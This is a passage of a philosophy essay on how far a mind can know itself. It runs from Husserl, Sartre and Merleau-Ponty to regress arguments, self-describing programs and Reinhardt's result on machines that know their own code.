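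A gradual death could not supply a case in which I falsely believe that I exist, even if Kant was right that a soul might fade away. A dying brain may well pass through stages at which it is indefinite whether there is still a person. But as I fade, my ability to consider the question fades too. If I am still considering it, I exist, and if I am not, I have no belief that needs a margin of error.

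Williamson allows that a condition may perhaps be luminous if it obtains in every case. Existing does, since each of his cases has someone in it by definition. But a person in dreamless sleep exists and is hardly in a position to know it. The cogito requires only that whenever I consider whether I exist, I do. My belief that I exist is then as safe as a belief can be, because there is no situation, similar or not, in which I hold it falsely. The same goes for "I am thinking".

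This is not true of everything that Descartes placed alongside them, such as seeming to feel heat. On Williamson's morning I do not seem to feel heat at dawn, but I do at noon, so the argument applies to seeming to feel heat just as it does to feeling cold. Descartes could answer that he is certain only of what he perceives clearly and distinctly, and that nobody perceives a borderline warmth in that way. But he would then have to know which of his perceptions are clear and distinct, and in the *Discourse* he admits that there is "some difficulty" in recognising them.

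## A certain core and an open horizon: Husserl, Sartre and Merleau-Ponty

Williamson separates "I exist" from "I feel cold" by asking which belief could easily have been false. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, drew a similar line in lectures he gave in Paris in 1929, but he asked how much of a thing we really have before us when we are certain of it. In the book he developed from the lectures, translated into English as *Cartesian Meditations* (1960), he praises Descartes for starting philosophy from "I am", but complains that Descartes treated the "I" as "a little tag-end of the world" that had survived the doubt and from which he could infer the rest.

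Husserl suspended his belief in the world, neither accepting nor denying that it exists, and examined what remained. He did not want to infer anything from the certainty that he existed. If I suspend my belief in this way while looking at a table, I no longer take a position on whether there is a table, but my experience is still a perception of this table. I can study everything I have ever perceived, remembered or wanted in the same way, as something I have experienced. Husserl calls the one who has these experiences the transcendental ego. He distinguishes it from the human being with a body and a date of birth, who is part of the world he has suspended belief in.

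### Two kinds of perfect evidence

Husserl uses "evidence" to mean an experience in which the thing itself is present to us. I may believe that a friend's front door is green because she told me so, but I have evidence of it, in his sense, when I see the door myself. Evidence can be perfect in two ways.

Evidence is *adequate* if it presents the thing completely, so that we are not presuming anything about it. No view of a house is adequate. From the street I see the front and take for granted that there is a back, with rooms in between. I can walk round to check, but then I lose sight of the front, and I will always be taking something else for granted. Husserl leaves open whether we could ever reach adequate evidence or only keep approaching it.

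Evidence that something exists is *apodictic* if it makes the thing's non-existence inconceivable. Certainty is not enough. Someone looking at a house is normally quite certain that it is there, but can still conceive of discovering that it is part of a film set. Husserl thinks that even a long stretch of consistent experience could turn out to be a coherent dream, so we have no apodictic evidence that the world exists. We do have apodictic evidence for "I am", because anyone who doubts that they exist must exist to doubt it, as Descartes saw.

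For most of his career Husserl thought that only adequate evidence could be apodictic. Osswald (2011), in *Apodicticidad y automanifestación*, dates the change to after about 1924, and reports Theodore De Boer's reconstruction of the older view, which Husserl held in his *Ideas* of 1913. It comes to this:

1. There is no perceiving without something perceived.
2. A thing in space shows only one side at a time, so later experience may always cancel what I now take myself to see.
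3. An experience of my own has no sides. When I reflect on it, I have all of it, and later experience cannot cancel it.
4. So if I am reflecting on an experience, that experience exists.

Premise 3 is the weak one. A feeling or thought has no front or back, but it lasts for a time, and while I reflect on one part, the earlier parts are already over.

### Hearing a melody

Husserl's favourite example in his lectures on time was a melody. Suppose somebody is whistling a tune I know and has reached the third note. If the first two notes had vanished from my mind, I would hear a single isolated sound. If they were still sounding for me as loudly as before, I would hear a chord. In fact I hear the third note as coming after the other two, so I must still be holding on to them *as just past*. Husserl calls this retention. I also expect the tune to go on in a certain way, which is why a wrong note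 surprises me. Husserl calls this expectation protention. Retention is part of hearing the tune in the first place, whereas in recollection I run through the tune again from the beginning, as I might that evening.

When I hear a melody, the living present is the note now sounding, along with the notes I retain and expect. The notes keep changing, but there is always something sounding now, something just past and something about to come. Alves (2024), in *On a Blind Spot in the Husserlian Reading of Descartes*, points out that Husserl's late manuscripts describe this present as both flowing and standing still, and treat it as the deepest layer of the self.

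In section 9 of the *Cartesian Meditations*, Husserl uses this to separate the two kinds of evidence. When I am certain that I exist, I experience only my living present "with strict adequacy". Around it lies what he calls a horizon, which I take to be mine but do not now experience. It includes my past, most of which is completely obscure to me, and my abilities and habits. I believe that I had a childhood, that I can swim and that I tend to interrupt people, much as I believe that the house has a back. But further experience might lead me to stop believing in the house altogether, whereas whatever I find out about my childhood or my manners, I will not find out that I do not exist.

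Husserl anticipates the objection that "I am" is uncertain too, because my past is part of me, I know it only through memory, and memory can deceive me. He answers that anyone who says this is arguing about the certainty of "I am" instead of looking at it. His reply is curt but fair. If my past is part of me, doubts about it are doubts about *what* I am or have been, and someone can be certain that a thing exists while knowing very little about it.

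### How far can I be deceived about myself?

Husserl then asks, "How far can the transcendental ego be deceived about himself?" In section 12 he concedes that the absolute certainty of "I am" does not extend to each of my particular experiences, past or present. He still hopes that it covers more than the bare fact that I exist. The details of my experience may be doubtful, but a universal structure could run through all of them and be beyond doubt. His example is the form of experience in time. Whatever I am experiencing, and however badly I describe it, it comes before some of my experiences and after others in a single stream.

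Husserl then suggests, more cautiously, that perhaps one can show that I am certain of being a concrete individual with experiences, abilities and dispositions of my own, which I could go on discovering without limit. I would then be certain that I have a character, but not of what it is. He does not claim to have shown this. He divides the work into two stages. The phenomenologist first describes experience as trustingly as a naturalist describes nature, and only then asks which of these descriptions are beyond doubt.

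Lerner (2010), in *The Cartesian Meditations' Foundational Discourse*, finds that the adequate part shrinks as Husserl's *Cartesian Meditations* proceeds. On her reading, Husserl could claim adequate evidence only for the empty form of "I am" and for some general facts about experience, such as that every present has a past and a future, and that nothing can undo what has happened. Iso Kern, whose criticism Osswald reports, goes further. To know any content of my present experience, I must be able to come back to it and identify it as the same, which requires memory. So I can't be absolutely certain of any content, even in the present. I can still be certain that I exist, that I exist in time, and that my consciousness is directed at objects and belongs to me.

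The melody shows why Kern is hard to answer. Husserl needs the living present to have some content that I can't be wrong about. If it includes the notes I retain, it has content, but I may be wrong about those notes, since they are over. If it includes only what is sounding at this instant, I can hardly be wrong, but an instant of sound is too short to be a tune or even a note.

Osswald's solution is to distinguish the experience of the present that I examine in reflection, which is an object and may mislead me, from the present as I live through it, which is not an object for me. Any act of reflection presupposes this lived present, because there must already be a stream of experience for me to reflect on. This is a good defence of the claim that I certainly exist in time, but, as Osswald acknowledges, it gives up the hope of certainty about any particular thing in my mind.

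### Counting without thinking of oneself

Jean-Paul Sartre made this lived awareness the centre of his own account. In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre (1943) describes a man counting cigarettes who, when asked what he is doing, can answer at once. Sartre points out that the answer also covers the moments before anybody asked, when the man was not reflecting. He infers that the man was aware of counting all along, and that Descartes could reflect on his thinking only because he was already aware of it in this way.

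Sartre also argues from the nature of counting. To count to twelve, I must take each step as part of the same count, so I must be aware of my purpose throughout, although I am not thinking about it. This is less convincing than the man's answer, because a turnstile keeps a running total without any awareness, and some process in me might do the same. The man's answer is harder to explain away, because it is hard to see how he could report so promptly on what he had been doing if he had been entirely unaware of it.

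A third argument, from Sartre, is too quick. He holds that if I were conscious of a table without being conscious that I was, my consciousness would be unconscious, which is absurd. But a person who is conscious of the table and not of their own seeing is conscious of one thing and unconscious of another, which is no contradiction. Leibniz could consistently think that our minds were full of such perceptions.

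Sartre insists that this awareness is not a piece of knowledge about oneself, since each knower would then need another to know it. He puts the "of" in "consciousness of self" in brackets to show that only grammar requires it. The awareness also doesn't contain everything about what one is doing. Sartre mentions Jean Piaget's finding that children who can add correctly cannot explain afterwards how they did it. He uses this to argue that one can know something without knowing that one knows it. The finding shows just as well that a child may be aware of adding and not know the method.

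### Repugnance and hatred

Some years earlier, Sartre (1937), in *The Transcendence of the Ego*, had worked out how much reflection can be sure of. His example is a man called Peter. I see Peter and feel a convulsion of disgust and anger. Sartre holds that I cannot be mistaken when I say that I feel a violent repugnance for Peter at this moment. If I say that I *hate* him, however, I may be wrong. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

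1. Reflection is certain only about the experience I am now having.
2. My repugnance is an experience I am now having, and there is no more to it than I feel.
3. To hate Peter is to have felt this way before and to be going to feel it again. I hate him even while I am busy with something else and feel nothing towards him.
4. So my hatred goes beyond anything I can now experience.
5. So I can be certain of my repugnance, but it will always be possible to doubt that I hate Peter.

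Sartre thinks hatred is real, not a fiction or a mere guess. He compares it to an inkstand, which is real although we see it from one side at a time. Each fit of disgust likewise shows me one side of my hatred. He then describes someone who shouts "I detest you" and at once takes it back, explaining that he only said it in anger. Sartre calls the first kind of reflection impure, since it makes a claim about the past and future, and the second pure, since it is limited to the anger the person felt.

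The distinction lets Sartre avoid two opposite mistakes. People who notice that they have been wrong about whom they love often conclude that introspection is worthless and that someone else must decode their feelings. Sartre thinks Freud's followers make this mistake. Others notice that they cannot doubt their disgust and suppose that they cannot doubt their hatred either. In his view, both groups miss that the disgust and the hatred are different things.

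Premise 3 is plausible and explains much of what people get wrong about their feelings. Premise 1 is too strong. The word "repugnance" classifies what I feel, and people misclassify what they feel, as Spener's hungry person does in judging that they are exhausted and low. I might mistake nausea caused by something I ate for disgust at Peter. Sartre could say that I am still certain of *this*, whatever it is, but then I can't say what I am certain of, and Kern's difficulty about content returns. There is still a difference of degree, because the report on my disgust makes no claim about the future and so can go wrong in fewer ways than the report on my hatred.

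The same is true of character. We form the idea that someone is spiteful from several hatreds and resentments, and Sartre thinks that preconceived ideas and social influences play a very large part in this. It may seem evident to me that I am jealous, and I may still be mistaken. He adds that there is no true me of which I am ignorant, only an object, the ego, which is by its nature open to doubt. He even allows that I may have constructed my ego entirely from false memories, and remarks that Descartes' deceiver has the power to bring this about.

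Sartre rejects Husserl's claim that "I am" is apodictic. When I am absorbed in a novel, he says, I am conscious of the book and its heroes, but there is no "I" in my consciousness. The "I" appears only when I reflect, "like a pebble at the bottom of the water". He holds that "There is consciousness of this chair" is certain, but that someone who says "*I* am conscious of it" affirms more than they know. For the example of the novel he relies on his memory of reading, and he admits that this memory is questionable. A person can also fail to remember the "I" because they never attended to it, and Husserl can accept that they didn't.

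Much of the quarrel is about what "I" means. Sartre's ego is the whole of a person's states, actions and traits, and nobody is certain of that whole. If "I" refers only to whoever is having this experience, Husserl has the better case. Sartre himself says that nobody wonders "Perhaps I have an ego" as they might wonder whether they hate Peter. Alves sides with neither. He argues that Descartes and Husserl both overlooked an original "there is", an encounter with being in which the "I" first discovers itself as the one addressed. But his "there is" concerns being in general, while Sartre's concerns consciousness, and it doesn't refute the claim "I am", though that claim no longer comes first.

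Hazel Barnes, who translated *Being and Nothingness*, explains that if Pierre and his friend Paul both wonder whether Pierre loves a certain woman, they are considering the same object, and Pierre has no privileged view of it. He may judge better or worse than Paul, depending on his good sense. Barnes adds that consciousness cannot view itself as a whole, because the consciousness doing the looking is never among the things it looks at.

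### Mistaken love

Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Sartre's friend and colleague, doubted that a feeling can be divided so neatly into a certain moment and a doubtful remainder. The chapter "The Cogito" in his *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) begins with seeing. Descartes retreated from "I see a light" to "I seem to see a light", which he took to be certain. Merleau-Ponty objects that I cannot be certain that I see an ashtray while doubting whether there is one, since seeing an ashtray, in the full sense, means being in contact with it. If I retreat to "I seem to see", I am describing a possible seeing, not an actual seeing inside me that is safe from doubt. I understand what a possible seeing is only because I sometimes really see things.

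Merleau-Ponty is right about how we come to understand "seem", but Descartes could accept this point about meaning and still be certain of how things seem to him. The chapter is more original about feelings. One might grant that perception involves outside things and still expect love to be safe from doubt, because loving someone appears to consist in being conscious of loving them. Merleau-Ponty replies that love can be mistaken. I may once have said I loved someone and now see that it was not love. I was not lying, and I did not merely use the wrong word for what I felt. I did feel it, and it shaped my life for a while.

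Merleau-Ponty uses mistaken love to reject two views. On the first, love is nothing but what I am conscious of, so I loved someone as long as I believed I did, and my love was never false. On the second, love is a hidden fact that causes my feelings, so my real feeling was somewhere else in me, and what I was living through was an illusion. In mistaken love, he says, I loved certain qualities, such as a smile that reminded me of someone else's, and not the person's own way of being. I was also never wholly taken up in it. Parts of my life, past and future, remained untouched, and I kept room for other things. So mistaken love already differed from real love at the time, but the difference lay in the feeling's place in my life as a whole, and I could not tell this from the feeling itself.

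Merleau-Ponty treats the reverse case in the same way. Someone may discover that they have been in love for weeks. Looking back, they notice how they hurried to each meeting and how dull the days between seemed. He thinks their love was the way they were living, which they had not yet had occasion to recognise, rather than something hidden in the unconscious.

Cassam and Nussbaum disagreed over whether Proust's Marcel loved Albertine before he admitted it. Merleau-Ponty's view falls between theirs. He thinks the love was there before Marcel recognised it, but not as a finished fact for him to infer. His account also improves on Sartre's in one respect. For Sartre, each pang of attraction is complete in itself, and the only question is whether more will follow. For Merleau-Ponty, a hundred pangs might not add up to love, which matches how people talk about infatuation.

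It is harder to say how anyone could tell a true love from a mistaken one, since a true love may also end. Merleau-Ponty thinks true love ends when one of the two people changes, whereas people discover that a love was mistaken when they come back to themselves. But the person who has to decide has just fallen out of love and has reasons to belittle what they felt. Their memory of having kept part of themselves back may be accurate or merely convenient. If the difference lies in the place of the feeling in a whole life, nobody can be certain of it while that life is going on.

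### The tacit cogito

Merleau-Ponty concluded that I am sure of loving, willing or doubting only insofar as I actually do these things. I become certain that I am doubting by doubting, not by first observing my doubt and then certifying it. This is close to what Hintikka later said about performance. Merleau-Ponty then noticed that Descartes's readers instead get their certainty from a book. They follow the words "I am thinking, I exist" in Latin or French, and the language supplies the thoughts. He called this the spoken cogito.

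Merleau-Ponty argued that readers could not understand Descartes's words unless they had already been in touch with their own lives. This contact, the *tacit cogito*, is only a vague hold on oneself and the world, like that of an infant taking its first breath. People notice it mainly in extreme situations, such as when they fear death. He admitted that it becomes a cogito in the proper sense only when someone has put it into words.

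Merleau-Ponty withdrew the idea of a tacit cogito in a working note of January 1959, published after his death in *The Visible and the Invisible* (1964). "What I call the tacit cogito is impossible," he wrote. He reasoned that one must have words to have the idea of thinking at all, and to turn back from the world to one's consciousness of it. He had attributed a thought that only a speaker can have to a mind that did not yet speak.

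In the same notes, Merleau-Ponty keeps a silent world of perception, which has a sense of its own, and asks how speech arises from it. An infant in pain still feels the pain but has no wordless version of "I think, therefore I am". His reasons for withdrawing the tacit cogito therefore count less against Sartre's pre-reflective self-awareness, since Sartre never held that the man counting cigarettes was thinking about himself. But the man can answer "I am counting" only because he has learned the words.

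### Does reflection only make explicit what was there?

If the man can say straight away that he is counting, perhaps reflection only puts into words what he was already aware of. Then the horizon that Husserl, Sartre and Merleau-Ponty describe would be less of an obstacle than they believed, because I would already be aware of everything in my mind and would only need to express it.

Matthew Boyle has the most developed theory of this kind, though he does not draw that conclusion from it. *Transparency and reflection* (Boyle 2020) argues for a Sartrean interpretation of an odd fact about self-knowledge. If someone asks whether I believe it will rain, I think about the weather rather than look inside myself. Philosophers call this "transparency", which is unrelated to the self-transparency that textbooks credit to Descartes. The puzzle is how thinking about the weather can entitle me to a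 claim about my beliefs.

Boyle gave the fuller version in a 2024 book, and Brink (2025) sets out Boyle's solution in *Nonpositional Consciousness and the Form of Thinking*. I can see, imagine or want the same cat, and each is a different way of having it in mind. On Boyle's account, I grasp this difference in seeing or wanting the cat, without making the act an object. My grasp shows in what I do. When I see the cat, for example, I am ready to think of it as "this cat" and to find out more about it by looking. So I can say "I see a cat" without observing myself or making an inference. Provided I have the concept of seeing, the seeing itself gives me all the justification I need.

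Sartre's doubt about the "I" remains, since I might be aware only that there is seeing going on. Boyle replies with a spatial example. A creature can treat a cup as "to the left" without thinking of it as "to the left *of me*". To think the second, it must grasp that one thing can be to the left of another and that it is itself one of the two. This is a real advance, but the creature's sense of left, right, near and far was already organised around a single point of view. When it says "of me", it expresses this existing unity rather than noticing a new object. Boyle thinks the same of belief, because holding several things true means holding them together as parts of one outlook on the world.

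Here Boyle parts from the Sartre of 1937, for whom reflection *adds* the "I". Boyle thinks the "I" has a basis in what comes before reflection. His explanation is better than the appeal to remembered reading, because it says what the "I" contributes. Brink objects that it may yield too many subjects. One point of view unites what I see and another unites what I believe, and Boyle has not explained why the one who sees is the one who believes. She suggests that Kant's "I think", which must be able to accompany *all* my representations, would supply the missing unity if we understand it as an awareness we have in thinking, not an awareness of an object.

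The claim that reflection makes explicit what was already there fits each of the three phenomenologists differently. Husserl largely accepts it. He says that reflection alters an experience, since I can no longer be simply absorbed in looking at a house once I attend to my looking, but that its task is to unfold what was in the experience rather than to repeat it. The claim doesn't cover my past and my habits, though, because the present experience contained only my presumption that I had them. I can make that presumption explicit with perfect accuracy and still be wrong about my past.

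Much the same is true of Sartre's hatred. Reflection can make explicit the disgust I felt but not next year's disgust, so when I say "I hate him" I am not expressing something I already had. Merleau-Ponty's lover is a better case for the claim, since the love was there in the hurrying and the dull days. But each hurried walk was only part of the love. The lover had to put the parts together, which is already interpretation and could have gone wrong. And if Merleau-Ponty's note of 1959 is right, the word "love" contributes to the interpretation, because it brings ideas of what lovers do and feel that the lover did not get from the walks.

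Boyle's account is therefore a theory of how I can speak for the states I am in as a perceiver, thinker and agent. On this account, when I see, believe or want something, I have a basis for saying so. In *Transparency and Reflection*, Boyle also grants that we can be mistaken about ourselves in many respects, but holds that these mistakes occur against a background of basic self-understanding that any human subject can have. This is reasonable, but such self-understanding is compatible with a great deal of ignorance. I may still lack the right concept for what I feel, or not know why I feel it. The account also does not extend to abilities and traits, which are not ways of having an object in mind, so Cassam's Woody would still have to infer that he is fastidious. Even in the case of the cat, I may know that I see it but be unable to say how I recognised it, like the children who could add.

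## Whether a mind could contain a complete account of itself

Hazel Barnes's remark that consciousness cannot view itself as a whole belongs to an old family of arguments. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek doctor and sceptic, argued around AD 200 that thought cannot know itself at all. Williamson and Sartre gave reasons why people miss particular things in their own minds, but Sextus's reason would apply to any mind, however attentive and honest, because it concerns what it takes for anything to know itself.

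### By the whole or by a part

Galluzzo (2024), in *Plotinus and the Identity Theory of Truth*, reconstructs the argument, which comes from Sextus's *Against the Logicians*:

1. If thought knows itself, either the whole of it does the knowing or only a part does.
2. If the whole does the knowing, nothing is left over for it to know.
3. If only a part does the knowing, that part belongs to thought and so must know itself too. By step 2 it cannot do so as a whole, so it must use a part of itself, which must also know itself, and so on without end.
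4. So thought cannot know itself.

Step 2 assumes that a knower and what it knows are always two things. This is mostly true of touch, since a fingertip cannot press on itself. But in "This sentence is in English", the whole sentence describes the whole sentence. Step 3 also leaves out the possibility of a mind with two parts that each know the other. Together they would know everything in the mind, and neither would have to know itself.

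Plotinus, who founded Neoplatonism in the third century, would not have counted the two-part mind as a self-knower. In *Enneads V,3*, he agrees with Sextus that a mind does not know itself when one part of it knows another. The knowing part is then "merely something that knows something else", and the mind "knows the phase seen but not the seeing phase". He therefore has to show how a whole can know itself and still have something to know.

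Plotinus' answer concerns a divine mind he calls Intellect, which ranks second in reality, after the One. Intellect is nothing more than its thinking, and it thinks of the Forms, the eternal patterns of things. He holds that the Forms are themselves acts of thinking, identical with Intellect's own. So when Intellect thinks of them it is thinking of itself, and no separate part is needed to do the knowing. Galluzzo connects this with Plotinus' view of truth. If Intellect knew itself through an image, it would know the image, not itself, however good the likeness.

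That is a very high standard. I know my sister through how she looks and what she says, without being her. Plotinus accepts that human beings mostly fall short of it. "We are not the Intellectual-Principle", he writes. In ordinary reasoning we work on what the senses deliver, and we know that we do so and that there is something above our reasoning. A person gains Intellect's knowledge of itself only by becoming Intellect, and then knows himself as "no longer man". What he knows would also disappoint most people who want to know themselves, because the Forms include no facts about a particular person's life, such as what Maria had for lunch. Plotinus's reply to step 2 is coherent, but the mind to which it gives complete self-knowledge has no moods, memories or grudges.

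### Augustine and the whole mind

Augustine learned much from the Neoplatonists, but he makes his claim about every human mind. The mind cannot know itself in part and be ignorant of itself in part, argues Augustine, in *On the Trinity*, because "what it knows, it as a whole knows". Nawar (2022), in *Augustine's Master Argument for the Incorporeality of the Mind*, sets out the core of the argument in four steps:

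1. If something knows a thing, the whole of it knows that thing.
2. The mind knows itself.
3. So the whole of the mind knows itself.
4. So the whole of the mind knows the whole of the mind.

Step 1 is about the knower and is meant for minds, which Augustine thinks are too unified for one part to know something while another part does not. Step 3 is still only about who does the knowing. Step 4 is the first to apply the word "whole" to what the mind knows, and this is where the argument goes beyond its premises. A whole jury may know the defendant without knowing everything about the defendant. Augustine could answer that here the knower and the known are the same, so a mind that knows itself knows something that is a whole. But I can know a thing that is a whole without knowing all of it, as I know the street I live on though I have never been inside most of the houses.

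Augustine disclaims the strongest reading when he writes, "I do not say, it knows wholly". Nawar takes him to mean that the mind is acquainted with every part of itself but does not know every fact about itself, much as someone might be acquainted with all of New York without knowing every fact about it. This claim is sensible and much weaker than total self-knowledge. The argument still does not quite establish it, because people can know New York without ever having gone to Staten Island. Augustine needs the further assumption that a mind cannot know itself while being unacquainted with some part of itself. Many of his opponents would have granted this, since the Stoics too thought of the intellect as strongly unified, but someone who believes in unconscious wishes will not.

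In the same chapter, Augustine argues that a mind that has found part of itself and is looking for the rest knows that it has not yet found the whole. He concludes that "it knows how much the whole is", and he compares what it seeks to a thing that has slipped the memory. But a reader whose copy of a letter breaks off in mid-sentence knows that there was more without knowing how much. If the letter breaks off at the end of a sentence, the reader has no sign that a page is missing. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) derives something similar in a formal model of knowledge, where an agent can learn that she used to lack some knowledge but can never know whether she has now learned everything. Descartes had told Arnauld much the same about adequate knowledge.

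### The reflection that is left over

Leibniz argued against Locke that we cannot reflect on all our thoughts, because we would then have to reflect on each reflection too, and so on, and would never get to a new thought. Régis and the phenomenologists escape this regress by denying that awareness of a thought takes a second thought. But this pre-reflective self-awareness is not an account of anything. Sartre's man counting cigarettes was aware of counting before he reported it, and a complete account of his mind would have to include that report.

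Ryle makes the argument in terms of comments in *The Concept of Mind*. I can comment on what I have just done, and then comment on my comment, but no comment is about itself, so the last one never has a comment on it. He thought this was why people who look for their selves feel that something keeps escaping them, since the self they are looking for is the one doing the looking.

So far, the regress shows only that my reflection always lags slightly behind my thoughts. It does not follow that something in the mind must stay hidden for good, and Ryle did not conclude that it must. A comment I leave out of one reflection can be included in the next. During a busy week, there may be an unanswered message in my inbox at every moment, though no message waits for more than an hour. In the same way, there can always be a thought I have not yet reflected on, even if there is no thought that I never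 reflect on.

It matters how far behind the account falls, though. Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, spends a year writing up the first day of his life. Bertrand Russell noted that if Shandy lived for ever and continued at this rate, no day would remain unwritten, since he would get to the hundredth day in the hundredth year. If he wrote for seventy years, he would cover only seventy days. People are in this second position, because reflection takes time and covers only some of the thoughts that occur meanwhile. The delay therefore leaves them ignorant of some of their thoughts, although they could have reflected on any one of those they missed. When they do reflect on a thought, they are already relying on memory, which brings back Kern's doubts about Husserl.

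Ryle's principle also has exceptions. The thought "I am thinking" is true of itself as well as of any other thought I am having, and the cogito depends on this. But the thought includes itself only because it states something true of every thought. I would need another thought to record anything more particular, such as the slight impatience that came with the first.

### A map of England in England

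The regress suggests that a complete description of oneself would have to go on for ever. The American philosopher Josiah Royce gave the best-known picture of this in an essay appended to *The World and the Individual* (1899). He imagined a surveyor who levels a patch of ground in England and draws an exact map of the country on it. Since the map is now part of England, it must include a smaller map of itself, which must include a still smaller one, and so on.

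At a scale of one to a hundred thousand, a map of a country six hundred kilometres long is six metres long. The map of the map is then 0.06 millimetres long, about the width of a hair, and the one inside that is a few atoms across. A real surveyor would have to stop there. Arithmetic gives the same answer. Let the map have *n* marks, and let the rest of England have *m* features. If every feature needs a mark of its own, and the marks are features too, then

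*n* = *m* + *n*,

which no finite number satisfies unless *m* is zero and there is nothing in England except the map. The two-part mind that seemed to slip past Sextus has the same trouble. If each part holds a separate mark for every detail of the other, neither has room for any detail that is not such a mark.

Royce saw no contradiction in a mind that represents itself completely. The mathematician Richard Dedekind had defined an infinite collection as one that can be paired off, item by item, with a part of itself, as the whole numbers can with the even numbers. An infinitely detailed map that contains a copy of itself can be paired off with that copy in the same way. Royce concluded that a self which represented itself completely would also be infinite. If he was right, only an infinite mind could know itself completely, so a human mind could not.

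But the equation holds only if every feature has its own mark. Much of what the map has to show is repetition, which a description can cover in a few words. The surveyor could draw the rest of England and write on the blank patch, "Here is this same drawing, a hundred thousand times smaller." A reader could work out the nested maps to any depth from that one line.

### A text that contains itself

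A finite text can describe itself exactly, with nothing left out. Here is an instruction in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction copies the words inside its quotation marks twice, once without the marks and once with them, and so reproduces the whole instruction. There is no regress, because the quoted text has two uses. It is the text to copy, and its unquoted copy is the order to do the copying. Cells reproduce in a similar way. They read their DNA as instructions for building proteins, and they also copy it without reading it as instructions. John von Neumann worked out this double use for self-reproducing machines before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

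Programs can do the same, and the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees it for every ordinary programming language. Suppose all programs are numbered so that each number encodes the full text of one program. The theorem states that for any computable procedure *f* that turns every program number into a program number, some program *n*₀ behaves exactly as program *f*(*n*₀) does. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, derives a self-describing program from it. Let *r* be the procedure that takes a number *y* and returns the number of a program that only prints *y*. By the theorem, some program *n*₀ behaves just like program *r*(*n*₀), which prints *n*₀. So program *n*₀ prints its own number, which encodes its full text.

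So some finite things can contain a complete description of how they work. Svozil warns, however, that such a description is "no entitlement to omniscience". No program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, so even a machine that has its own text may be unable to foresee what it will do. He also warns that having a complete theory of a system is different from finding one, and that there is no general method for working out a system's rules from watching what it does. The self-printing program has its description because its author, or the construction in Kleene's theorem, put it there, whereas people have to learn about themselves mostly by watching.

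### The plan and the present state

A program's text stays the same while the program runs, but the contents of its memory change. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can be written to obtain its own text, but it does not provide a running report on the program's memory. The same distinction applies to a mind. A complete account of how Maria's mind works would not by itself include what she is feeling at lunch.

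The present state is harder to record. A system of five switches, each either 0 or 1, has 32 possible states. If three of the switches serve as a record of the whole system, the record can take only 8 values, so at least one value must fit four or more states, however the switches work. If the record is 101, for example, the other two switches might still be 00, 01, 10 or 11.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case much as the switch example does. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or ways of varying, than the whole system. When two states of the whole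 leave the observer in the same condition, the observer cannot tell them apart.

The count assumed that all 32 states could occur. If the first two switches of the record are instead wired to match the two outside it, only 8 states are possible, one for each value of the record, so the record fixes the state of the whole system. For example, if the record reads 101, the outside switches must read 10. The record fixes the outside switches by matching them, and its own three because its value is their state, which is a thin version of Plotinus' identity of knower and known. A looser regularity helps less. If the two outside switches always agree with each other but are not wired to the record, 16 states are possible and each value of the record fits two of them.

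So regularities can weaken the limit and, if they are strict enough, remove it. But then the rest of the system can do nothing that the record does not already show. Likewise, a self-transparent mind could not have feelings that varied independently of its beliefs about them, and it seems odd for a lover's jealousy to depend so closely on the lover's beliefs about it.

Another limit applies to observers of any size. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument, which assumes a complete list or a perfect test and then constructs a case that defeats it. He calls an observation of a property perfect if the observer always gets "yes" when the property is present. For a property that is definitely either present or absent, the observer must also be able to observe its absence perfectly. Aerts proves that every observer has some properties of this definite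 kind that it cannot observe perfectly in itself. For example, an observer might show its answers on a dial that reads "yes" or "no", and test whether its own dial reads "no". If the dial reads "no", the correct answer is "yes", and if it reads "yes", the correct answer is "no", so the observer cannot be right. Somebody standing next to it can read the dial correctly, but that person will also have properties they cannot observe perfectly in themselves.

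People can also be asked questions about themselves that they can't answer correctly. If you ask a friend, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and they can reply only "yes" or "no", either answer will be wrong, though you could correctly predict it beforehand. This blind spot is tiny, and it depends on the question being about its own answer.

Svozil derives a further limit by assuming that any measurement a system makes of itself changes what it measures. In classical physics one can make this disturbance as small as one likes, but in quantum physics it has a minimum size. Similarly, in ordinary introspection, someone who notices how relaxed they feel may at once feel less relaxed. But the argument requires the disturbance to alter every possible result, and some results stay the same when checked. If I check whether I am thinking, the checking cannot turn a "yes" into a "no".

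### Machines that know their own code

The self-printing program contains its text, but nothing in the program marks that text as its own. Someone could likewise read a complete description of their own brain and think it was a stranger's. Logicians have studied machines that do recognize their own descriptions. They say a machine *knows* a sentence if a certain program, left running, will eventually list that sentence. The machine knows arithmetic and whatever follows logically from what it knows, and if it knows something, it also knows that it knows it. It is truthful if everything it knows is true. They ask whether a truthful machine can know both its own code (the number of the program that lists what it knows) and that it is truthful.

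William Reinhardt showed that it cannot. The reason is close to Kurt Gödel's famous argument about the limits of proof:

1. Suppose that a truthful machine knows that its code is *e*, and also knows that everything it knows is true.
2. It can construct a sentence of arithmetic, *G*, that is true if and only if program *e* never lists *G*.
3. If program *e* listed *G*, then *G* would be false, and the machine would know something false. So program *e* never lists *G*, and *G* is true.
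4. The machine knows every premise used in step 3, so it can reach the same conclusion. It therefore knows *G*, and program *e* lists *G* after all.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the machine must lack one of the two pieces of self-knowledge in step 1. A machine can have either one without the other. Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code, without knowing which. Such a machine cannot construct *G* because it does not know the number *e*. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which code it has but does not know that it is truthful. This machine can construct *G* but cannot take step 4.

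Alexander's construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem. For each number *n*, consider a machine that assumes arithmetic, the rules about knowledge, and that its own code is *n*, but does not assume that what it knows is true. For most *n* the assumption about its code is wrong, because a program with a different number lists the machine's conclusions. That program's number can be computed from *n*, so by the recursion theorem there is an *n* for which program *n* lists the same conclusions. The machine that assumes this *n* is right about its own code, though it started with the number as an assumption and did not discover it by introspection.

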